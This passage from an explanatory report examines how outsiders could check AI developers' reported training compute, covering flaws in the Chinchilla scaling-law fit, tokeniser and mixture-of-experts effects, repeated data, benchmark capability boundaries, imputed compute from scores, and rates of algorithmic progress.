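The strangest figure was a confidence interval. One quantity calculated from the law describes how quickly the best model size grows with compute, and DeepMind gave its range as 0.454 to 0.455. From 240 runs, Besiroglu and colleagues got a range about 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a range 50 times narrower needs 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. (At one point the replication multiplies by 2,116 instead of 2,500, which would give about 508,000, but the conclusion is the same.)

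A mistake in the fitting program made DeepMind's 2022 result look extremely precise, as an invented number might. DeepMind had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped too early. It had also estimated its uncertainty by repeating the fit on resampled data, and those repeats stopped near their starting points too, so they agreed closely with each other. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this explanation.

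Rounding caused most of the poor fit. The paper gave β as 0.28, but comments left in its source file gave 0.2849. The difference changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) later found another discrepancy in the same paper, described in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They calculated the sizes of 50 of DeepMind's models from the dimensions listed for each one. A standard formula disagreed with the reported size for all 50, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. DeepMind probably counted parameters differently, because a slightly changed formula matched 44 of the 50. The fitted law was almost the same whichever set of sizes was used.

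Schaeffer and colleagues also multiplied every model's size by the same false factor and repeated the fit. The constant *A* changed to compensate, and the other constants stayed about the same. A developer that understated the size of all its models by the same percentage could therefore still publish a scaling law that fitted its results well.

### How much the constants depend on the fit

The replication matters for the worked example because the choice of constants can hide a tenfold understatement of training data. With DeepMind's original constants, unrounded, the predicted loss for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens is 2.036. With the refitted constants, the predicted loss is almost exactly the same for that model trained on 10 trillion tokens. If a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens but reported 1 trillion, a checker using the original constants would see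 nothing odd.

Restoring the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded raises the prediction for 10 trillion tokens from 2.035 to about 2.09, which is also a bigger change than the understatement causes. They had good reason to exclude these runs, because each used fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, while modern models use hundreds or thousands. Still, a formula that has to be accurate to 0.01 shouldn't depend this much on five runs out of 245.

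Part of the difficulty is that the example lies well outside the original experiments, in which no model was trained on more than 500 billion tokens. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how quickly predictions diverge outside the range of the data. For four real sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, they looked for other constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set, equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

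Some of this disagreement came from the standard search, which produced fits with errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. A better search can't remove all of it, because in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75.

Decisions made before the fitting matter too. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and repeated many of the choices on three sets of runs, one of them their own. They found that:

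- Using one learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) for every model, instead of tuning it for each, changed the fitted law dramatically.
- Leaving out all models above about 100 million parameters caused a major shift in the recommended model size.
- Leaving out the parameters in the table that converts tokens to numbers changed one of the laws substantially, and the gap grew with scale.
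- Starting the search from DeepMind's published constants led back to nearly the same constants, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit.
- Replacing a full count of operations with 6 × *N* × *D* made no visible difference.

Li and colleagues mostly compared the model sizes that each law recommended, so their results can't be converted directly into errors in predicted loss. But an outsider often can't find out which choices a developer made. Of the 51 papers, 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 published their analysis code. Only 13 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

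A popular alternative to fitting all five constants at once is to train models of different sizes with the same compute and fit a parabola to their losses to find the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in this method as well.

### The text and the tokeniser

An outsider can measure the loss of any model with public weights by running it on a chosen text. The result can be compared with a scaling law's prediction only if the models used to fit the law were tested on the same text and used the same tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens.

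The tokeniser matters because loss is an average per token. If one tokeniser's tokens are 10% longer than another's, the same text contains fewer of them, and each one is harder to predict. A model equally good at predicting the text would have a loss of about 2.29 instead of 2.08, a difference four times as large as the effect of the tenfold understatement. Researchers can correct for this by measuring loss in bits per byte, which divides the total loss on the text by its length in bytes.

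The loss also depends on the choice of text, and there is no simple correction for that. Computer code is more repetitive than fiction, and a model trained mostly on code will be better at predicting code. The quality of the training data changes the formula's constants too. Besiroglu and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers, in an earlier paper on scaling, found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower with better data. A developer that filtered its text carefully could therefore report its token count honestly and still get a lower loss than the formula predicts.

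This gives the developer a large advantage over an outsider. It can train small models on its own data, with its own tokeniser and design, and fit a scaling law that applies to its next large model. An outsider usually has to use a law fitted to another developer's experiments.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Borrowing a scaling law is especially risky when the model designs differ. DeepMind's law is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many of the largest models today are mixtures of experts, which use only some.

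Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model on the same 1 trillion tokens. The first had 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and the second had 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model used less than a seventh of the compute but reached a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks.

The Chinchilla formula has no correct value of *N*, the parameter count, for a mixture-of-experts model. The dense model's predicted loss is 2.09. Entering the 0.85 billion active parameters gives 2.28, which is much too high, and entering all 17.5 billion gives 2.03, which is too low. With 0.85 billion parameters, the predicted loss stays above about 2.20 however much text the model is trained on, so a checker who used the active parameters would conclude that an honest report was impossible.

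Newer scaling laws also account for the model's design. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) fits one to Amazon's mixture-of-experts models, the largest of which had 79 billion parameters in total. This law keeps the separate data term but replaces the size term with several that depend on the total number of parameters, the fraction of them that each token skips, and how small the experts are. It has eleven constants instead of five. When the researchers fitted the law without the largest models and then predicted those models' losses, the typical error was 0.008.

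Sarkar and colleagues found that data mattered more than it does in the refitted Chinchilla formula. The loss fell more slowly as tokens were added but kept falling for longer. If their data term holds for trillions of tokens, going from 14.8 trillion to 29.6 trillion would lower the loss by about 0.022, compared with 0.007 under the refitted Chinchilla formula. A drop of 0.022 is nearly three times the typical error, so Amazon might notice if a report on one of its own models gave only half the tokens used.

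An outsider checking DeepSeek-V3 couldn't rely on the same law, because Amazon used its own text and training methods. Even within Amazon's experiments, the constants of a simpler law changed substantially when the size of the experts changed.

### Repeated data

The Chinchilla formula also assumes that a model sees every token once. Developers now often train on the same text several times, so a reported "10 trillion tokens" could mean 10 trillion different tokens or 2.5 trillion seen four times. In the second case, the developer could also truthfully report a dataset of 2.5 trillion tokens.

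How much extra passes help depends on the model. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of up to 361 million parameters on the same text for up to 16 passes. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after four or five passes when models processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten when they processed 300.

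Too many passes over the same data can make a model worse, because it starts to memorise its training text. Lovelace and colleagues add a penalty to the Chinchilla formula to account for this. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra passes and to the number of parameters per unique token. They found that strong weight decay, a technique that keeps parameters small, reduces the penalty by about 70%.

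Mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable to repeated training data. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared them with dense models that had the same number of active parameters. Among the smallest models, the dense ones tolerated about eight passes over the data, while the mixture-of-experts models were clearly harmed after four and fell behind the dense ones at 32. The damage depended on total parameters, so an estimate based on active parameters would be too low. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, reduced the damage considerably.

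The order of the repeats also affects the loss. Chai and Xiong divided the text into blocks and trained on each block several times before moving to the next. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading out the repeats. If a token is about four bytes long, that is roughly 1.3 nats per token, the unit used in the Chinchilla formula. The reported model size, token count and compute would be the same for either order.

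Most of these effects make a model worse than a formula based on total tokens would predict, so repetition is unlikely to explain a model that performs too well for its reported total. But repetition could hide underreporting, because a model trained on far more tokens than its developer reported might still have a normal loss for the reported number.

Chai and Xiong also ran into the inversion problem when they used a fitted formula to estimate how much new data a run on repeated data was equivalent to. Errors of a few thousandths of a bit per byte shifted the answer substantially, and no consistent pattern emerged. They found a clear pattern when they instead trained comparison models on new data and took the answer from those measurements. A checker with enough compute could do the same, at least for small models.

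### From loss to benchmark scores

Developers rarely publicize a model's loss, and an outsider without the weights usually can't measure it. Most reports give benchmark scores instead, so the checker needs another formula to relate loss to scores.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tested how often such a formula works by checking whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Scores did so on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

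Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test that asks questions about a passage. Which collection seemed to produce better scores at a given loss depended on whether they measured loss on C4 or on computer code.

The details of an experiment also affected the pattern of scores. A second study used ten of the same tasks and some of the same training data. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. One difference was that the first study gave the models fewer answer choices.

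The 39% figure may be too pessimistic for a plausibility check. A checker could use only tasks with a reliable pattern, and the experiments may have been too narrow to reveal a pattern in some of the other tasks. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models tested had such similar losses, but it did show one in the first study, which covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that models with the same loss tend to get similar scores, even if they differ in size and training data.

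*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that loss corresponds to capability across different model sizes, designs and even tokenisers, provided that the training data stays the same. A developer can often meet that condition when comparing its own models, but an outsider comparing two companies' models usually can't. A better score may then mean only that one company trained on text more like the test.

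For a closed model, the checker would have to estimate the loss from the score, and then the amount of training data from the loss. In the worked example, the loss estimate would have to be accurate to 0.01 just to narrow the amount of data to a factor of about two. Researchers can avoid estimating the loss by comparing scores directly with reported compute across many released models.

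## What scores of released models reveal about their compute

Plotting the test scores of released models against their reported training compute gives a wide band of points that slopes upwards. A checker can draw a line along the top of the band and see whether a new model scores above it, or draw a curve through the band and read off how much compute a given score would normally take.

### Early comparisons across developers

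*How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024), an Epoch AI study, relates the scores of models from many developers to the models' training compute. It uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that suits test scores because very weak models score about as well as guessing, very strong ones score close to 100%, and more compute makes the most difference in between.

One curve can't fit every developer well, because developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied these differences in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using standard test scores for 77 models from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. A single general ability accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Within each family, this ability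 rose by a roughly constant amount each time compute doubled, but families differed in the size of that gain and in their ability at a given amount of compute.

Ruan and colleagues then converted each model's ability into the amount of compute Meta would have needed to match it using the Llama 2 method. This figure doesn't estimate the developer's actual compute, since the developer may have been more or less efficient than Meta. But others later used the same idea to estimate unreported compute.

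### The capability boundary

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough attempt to find the top of the band. They used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran open models through the same tests under the same conditions until March 2025. They tested another 2,400 models themselves.

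Most of these models are adaptations of a few base models. In the main leaderboard data, 633 entries build on Llama 3 8B alone. Zhang and colleagues counted only the base model's pre-training compute for each adaptation, leaving out any later training. A checker who uses their results should therefore count only the developer's pre-training compute.

For each test, they estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models trained with a given compute stay below. The boundary is a sigmoid:

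boundary score = *y*₀ + *L* × σ(*a* + *b* × log₁₀ *C*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^−*t*)

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *y*₀ is the lowest score on the curve, and *L* is how far the curve rises. The constants *a* and *b* set where it rises and how steeply. Because *b* can't be negative, more compute never lowers the boundary.

An ordinary fitting method would put the curve through the middle of the points. To push it to the top, the researchers penalised the two kinds of miss unequally. If *r* is a model's score minus the boundary score, the penalty is:

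penalty = max(0.98 × *r*, −0.02 × *r*)

A model one point above the curve therefore adds 49 times as much penalty as a model one point below it. Statisticians call this the pinball loss, which is unrelated to a language model's loss. The formula's sharp corner at *r* = 0 makes the best constants harder to find, so the researchers used a slightly rounded version: ln(1 + e^(50*r*))/50 − 0.02*r*.

An example shows why this penalty leaves 2% of models above the curve. Suppose 1,000 models have the same compute, with 20 above the curve and 980 below. Raising the curve by one point reduces the penalty for the 20 models by 20 × 0.98 = 19.6 and increases it for the others by 980 × 0.02 = 19.6. The changes cancel, so the curve is already in the best place. If 50 models were above the curve, raising it would reduce the total penalty, so the fitting program would raise it.

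About 2% of models therefore exceed the boundary even if every developer reports its compute honestly. Among 5,000 models, that is about 100.

For models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under twice the compute of IBM's Granite 3.0 8B, the estimated boundaries are:

| Test | What it covers | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | A mixture of difficult reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
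| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps about a piece of text | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42.4% |

Suppose a developer reports training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and scoring 65% on MMLU-Pro. Fewer than 2% of models trained with that much compute score so well, but the score would be less unusual for a model trained with ten times as much. The score is therefore a reason to doubt the report, though how strong a reason depends on how common false reports are. The score could also be high because the developer found a better method or because the training data contained the test questions.

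The 2% is also a share of all the models on the leaderboard, including many minor adaptations of other developers' models. A flagship model from a strong team is more likely than a typical entry to be in the top 2%, so exceeding the boundary is weaker evidence against that team.

### Why the boundary isn't the highest score

Comparing a new model with the best score anyone has achieved with the same compute can mislead, because the best score rises with the number of attempts. Llama 3 8B has hundreds of adaptations and some base models have only ten, so the best adaptation of Llama 3 8B would probably score higher than the best of those ten even if the two sets were equally good on average.

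A single unusual model can also set the maximum score for its size. Zhang and colleagues cite "Benchmaxx", an adaptation of Llama 3.2 1B that scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next-best adaptations of the same base model scored 36% and 8%. A checker who used the maximum as the limit would have to accept scores as high as Benchmaxx's from any model of that size. Genuine improvements usually appear in several related models, so an isolated jump suggests overfitting to the tests or leaked questions, though the researchers didn't investigate the cause.

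### How well the boundary holds for later models

A boundary fitted to old models is useful only if it also describes new ones. Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the boundary to each period and tested it on the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

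That is accurate enough for estimating what a given amount of compute can achieve, but less reassuring for someone who wants to accuse a developer. If only 96% of models actually fall below the boundary, 4% exceed it instead of 2%, which doubles the number of false alarms.

The best scores for a given compute rose on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, IFEval, so too many newer models exceeded the old boundary. Post-training also affects scores on these two tests more than on MMLU-Pro. Base models score far below the boundary on both tests but are already close to it on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is therefore a better choice for a plausibility check.

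The sigmoid boundary was only modestly more accurate than a flat line that ignored compute. Averaged over all six tests, the share of later models below the sigmoid differed from 98% by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for the flat line. The difference was small partly because a flat line can't be more than 2 points wrong among weak models, since at most 100% of them can be below it. The sigmoid's largest errors were in a few groups of models with medium to high compute, where a regulator would most want accuracy.

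There is less evidence about the largest models. Of the base models with at least ten adaptations in any period, the largest by compute are the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, at somewhat under 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. The researchers also fitted curves to public data on frontier models. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, did not.

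More encouragingly, the boundaries fitted to the leaderboard remained above the best scores of the 2,400 additional models released between April 2024 and March 2026, with exceptions mainly on MATH Level 5. Keeping the boundaries current needn't be expensive. By choosing which models to test, the researchers could recover nearly the same curves for about 20% of the full cost, and for as little as 5% on GPQA and MUSR.

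### Imputed compute

The boundary is useful when a developer has reported its compute. When it hasn't, outsiders can estimate the compute backwards from the scores. This estimate is called imputed compute, and Epoch AI uses it when it has too little information about a model's size, data or hardware. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect scores on many tests for models with known training compute.
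2. Fit a sigmoid to the scores on each test, with compute on the horizontal axis.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the new model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the answers from all the tests.

The third step runs the sigmoid in reverse. If *p* = (score − *y*₀)/*L* is how far up the curve the score lies, then:

log₁₀ *C* = (ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − *a*)/*b*

Near the top or bottom of the curve, a small change in the score produces a large change in the estimated compute. A test is therefore useful only for models whose scores are well away from both ends.

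The choice of comparison models also matters. For a list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI used only comparison models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because it expected the models it was assessing, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to be more efficient than Llama 3. Including older, less efficient models would have raised its compute estimates.

### What a few points are worth

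On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP do little better than guessing. Above that level, Epoch AI found that scores rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On the middle part of the curve, this gives a simple formula for converting a gap in scores into a ratio of compute:

factor = 10^(gap in points ÷ 12)

If a model scores 5 points above the trend for its reported compute, reaching that score would normally take 10^(5/12), or about 2.6, times as much compute.

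| Gap above the trend | Implied multiple of reported compute |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.5 |
| 3.6 points | 2 |
| 5 points | 2.6 |
| 10 points | 6.8 |
| 12 points | 10 |
| 18 points | 32 |

If a developer reported half the compute it used, its model's score would thus be only 3.6 points higher relative to the trend, a difference that is hard to distinguish from the test's own uncertainty. Epoch AI lists a score of 51% for Llama 3.1 405B, with a standard error of about 3 points. An error of 3 points changes the implied compute by a factor of 1.8, and an error of 6 points, about the most that chance would usually produce, changes it by a factor of 3.2.

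Scores on MATH Level 5 rise faster, by 17 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a 5-point gap there implies only about a twofold difference in compute. But the scores are much more scattered around that trend.

Combining many tests reduces the effect of chance, but ability must still be converted into compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. It then measured how quickly ability rose with compute in three Llama families. For each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, ability rose by 0.20 in Llama 2 but only 0.12 in Llama 3.1.

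That difference becomes large when a checker estimates compute from ability. GPT-4.5 has an ability of 2.09 on this scale and GPT-4o has 1.77, a gap of 0.32. If the two were equally efficient, the Llama 2 slope would imply that GPT-4.5 took e^(0.32/0.20), or about 5, times as much compute as GPT-4o. The Llama 3.1 slope would imply about 14 times as much. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why the Llama 3.1 slope was so low and were more suspicious of it than of the others.

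### Testing the method on models with known compute

Epoch AI measured the accuracy of imputed compute with leave-one-out cross-validation. It removed a model with known compute from the data, refitted the curves and estimated the model's compute from its scores alone. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error |
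|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 72B | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |

For Llama 3 70B, Epoch AI removed the whole Llama 3 family from the data, which made the test harder.

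Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B were both trained with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the method's estimates put both above it. A regulator that relied on the scores would have wrongly suspected Alibaba and Meta of under-reporting. DeepSeek would have appeared to under-report by even more, leaving out almost four-fifths of DeepSeek-V2's compute.

The "known" compute also comes from what developers report about their models and data. If all developers understated their compute by the same factor, the curves would shift, but the cross-validation results would be just as good. The method can therefore detect a developer whose reporting differs from the rest, but not misreporting that is common to all of them.

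These errors can be compared with the 90% ranges of Epoch AI's confidence grades, which depend on how much of an estimate is guesswork:

| Grade | Range either way | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | The developer reported the details, or the estimate needs only a mild assumption, such as ordinary utilisation |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | An important detail is ambiguous |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | The estimate rests almost entirely on plausible guesses |

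Imputed compute can be off by up to a factor of 5, so it fits best in the middle grade. It can support a claim that a report is wrong by a factor of 10, but it is too imprecise to show whether a model used 8 × 10²⁴ or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a remark about its cost

Anthropic hasn't published the training compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. Epoch AI estimated it at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's scores. Outsiders can compare this estimate with later statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the model had cost "a few $10M's to train" and that Anthropic hadn't used a larger or more expensive model in training it.

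The hardware formula can convert the imputed compute into a cost. At 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 25 million GPU-hours. These would cost about $51 million at $2 an hour, the rent DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. The cost would be $67 million at 30% utilisation or $40 million at 50%.

This agrees with the remark, but the remark is vague. On the same assumptions, $20 million would pay for 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $50 million for 3.6 × 10²⁵. Anthropic may also have used other chips or paid a different price. The comparison makes a tenfold error in the imputed figure unlikely, but it can't rule out smaller errors.

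Epoch AI also once set aside an estimate based on a developer's own statement because of a model's scores. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. But Inflection had reported 10²⁵ FLOP for its previous model, and Inflection-2.5 did better on a range of tests, so Epoch AI assumed the new model had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP.

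The statement may well have been true. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 has a 90% range of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so 40% of GPT-4's compute could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inflection might also have improved its methods and needed less compute than before.

### How much honest models differ

The errors in Epoch AI's cross-validation are small compared with the differences in a wider study. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models with their training compute, release date and developer. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores overall, and about 45% among ten major developers.

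They expressed the remaining variation as differences in compute efficiency. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. The largest difference between developers was a factor of 61. Models from the same developer also varied widely. After allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, that ratio was 186.

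We can use these numbers to roughly estimate how large an under-report must be before a boundary reveals it. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 41-fold difference between the 10th and 90th percentiles puts a boundary at the 98th percentile about 20 times above the median. The developer of a model with median efficiency could then report a twentieth of its compute before the model crossed the boundary, while a model at the 90th percentile would cross it if its developer understated compute by a factor of only about 3.

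Imputed compute was more accurate in Epoch AI's cross-validation partly because Epoch combined several tests and left out inefficient comparison models. Some of the spread that Mertens and colleagues found must also come from errors in the compute figures, since they relied on a website's estimates of size and training data for 16 models, mostly large proprietary ones. Even so, their results are a reason not to read too much into a single score.

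### Comparing like with like

The 12-point slope applies only if the new model took the same test in the same way as the comparison models. Tests with similar names can differ. For example, Zhang and colleagues give a boundary of 42.4% for the leaderboard's version of GPQA. That boundary can't be compared with DeepSeek-V2's score on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's evaluation, even though the model was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and scored almost the same, at 42%.

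Scores also depend on the prompt. Mertens and colleagues point out that the Open LLM Leaderboard showed each model four worked examples before a MATH Level 5 problem, while Epoch AI showed none. Many models also lose marks because of how they format their answers. Yi-1.5-34B scored 6% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's evaluation, although random guessing on four-option questions would give 25%. Epoch AI attributes scores below chance to models failing to understand the required answer format.

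Different versions of a test can produce much larger gaps. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the questions in its first three tiers. If a faulty question can't earn a mark, a perfect model would have scored 57% on those tiers. Epoch AI rescales the old scores to allow for this and uses the second version when it has results for both. A checker who compared an uncorrected score on the old version with a curve fitted to scores on the new one would greatly underestimate the model's compute.

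Scores can also differ between versions of a model. Llama 3 70B scored 38% on GPQA Diamond and Llama 3.1 70B scored 45%, although Epoch AI lists the same training compute for both. By the 12-point rule, that 7-point gap would suggest a fourfold difference in compute. The May 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 23% on MATH Level 5, and the September version scored 58%. At 17 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the second version would need more than 100 times the compute of the first. Changes in post-training are a far more likely explanation.

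The settings used to answer the questions can have a similar effect. To measure the upper end of a model's ability, Epoch AI takes its highest score across settings, including reasoning effort. This suits an index of ability, but a check on training compute would count gains from test-time compute as evidence of more training compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-4o scored 49%. Under the 12-point rule, this gap would imply a 56-fold difference in training compute. Epoch AI therefore doesn't impute training compute for reasoning models, which excludes many of today's leading systems.

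### Circular estimates

Compute imputed from scores can also bias later checks. Epoch AI estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by choosing the number that best matched the model's scores to the fitted curves. If someone later plots the model as evidence that scores follow compute, the point will fit well because the estimate came from the curves. Many such points would make the trend look tighter than it is, and a model with honestly reported compute that falls some distance from the trend would look more suspicious.

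Epoch AI warns against this and marks imputed values in its database so that other researchers can remove them. In a comparison of Chinese models with those from other countries, Epoch AI imputed compute for 11 models but kept those estimates out of its main dataset. Using imputed values was reasonable there because the analysis concerned how training compute had grown over time, not how it related to scores. Including them did not noticeably change the conclusion.

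A checker should therefore find out where each compute figure came from before fitting a curve. Outsiders' estimates for the same model can differ widely. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI imputed 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Mertens and colleagues used a figure of about 4 × 10²⁷, 62 times as much.

### High scores and low scores

A high score is better evidence that a developer under-reported its compute than a low score is that it over-reported. Reaching a given score takes a minimum amount of compute with the methods available at the time, so an unusually high score can show that the reported compute is too low. But a model trained with any amount of compute can score poorly if its data is poor, its design is bad, or it fails to answer in the right format.

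DeepSeek and Nvidia released DeepSeek-V2 and Nemotron-4 340B about five weeks apart in 2024, and both models scored 42% on GPQA Diamond when Epoch AI tested them. Nvidia used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times as much as DeepSeek. People might reasonably have doubted DeepSeek's figure if it had been even lower, but Nvidia's higher figure needs no special explanation, because a developer can easily use more compute than a score requires.

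This makes over-reported compute very hard to detect from scores. If a company trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and claimed 10²⁶, the model would typically score about 12 points below the GPQA Diamond trend for its claimed compute. The difference in compute between DeepSeek-V2 and Nemotron-4 corresponds to about 15 points on the same trend, so a 12-point shortfall is within the range of models whose developers reported compute honestly.

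Imputed compute has the same limitation. It is an estimate of what a reasonably efficient developer would have needed, so it will be too low for a model whose developer wasted compute. This could explain part of the disagreement over GPT-4.5, but the larger figure could also be wrong. To show that a developer had exaggerated, an outsider would need other evidence, such as how many chips the developer had or how much electricity they used.

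## How quickly the compute needed for a given score falls

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. A curve fitted to older models therefore overstates the compute a new model needs, and a checker who doesn't adjust for this will suspect honest developers.

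Suppose a company says its new model matches a two-year-old one with 30 times less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the saving to expect after *t* years is:

expected saving = *r*^*t*

If the compute needed for a given score falls 3× a year, two years of ordinary progress would save 9×, so a claimed 30-fold saving over that period is surprising. The same claim is modest if the rate is 16× a year, which would save 256×. A 30-fold saving matches a rate of about 5.5× a year, and published estimates fall on both sides of that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by the researcher Anson Ho, collects estimates whose error ranges run from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

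### Regressions over time

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual historical baseline. It fits scaling laws that also account for time to more than 200 test results for language models on two standard collections of text, covering 2012 to 2023. In simplified form, *N* in the Chinchilla formula becomes *N* × e^(*at*) and *D* becomes *D* × e^(*bt*), where *t* is the number of years since a starting date. A later model behaves as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. Reaching the same loss takes fewer parameters and fewer tokens each year, so the compute needed, which is proportional to *N* × *D*, falls by a factor of e^(*a* + *b*) a year.

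In a 2024 regression, the compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is 2.8× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with a range of 1.8× to 5.3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a rate of 2–6× a year, citing a 2024 study. But Epoch AI reports that rerunning the 2024 regression with updated data widened the interval to 1.5–64× a year.

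Compute rose at the same time as methods improved, so a regression can't easily separate their effects on model performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020. Quite different estimates of how much each contributed can fit the data about equally well. The 2024 formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, its lead author, accepts that this could bias the result badly, and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true rate of improvement in methods might be as much as nine times slower.

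In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two causes using the slopes they had measured in the Llama families, where the training method stayed the same. Those slopes averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, ability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given ability fell about 6× a year.

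The range around that figure was wide, from 1× to 50×, mainly because the result depends on the slope. Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. The central estimate rises to 9× if the calculation follows the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable ones.

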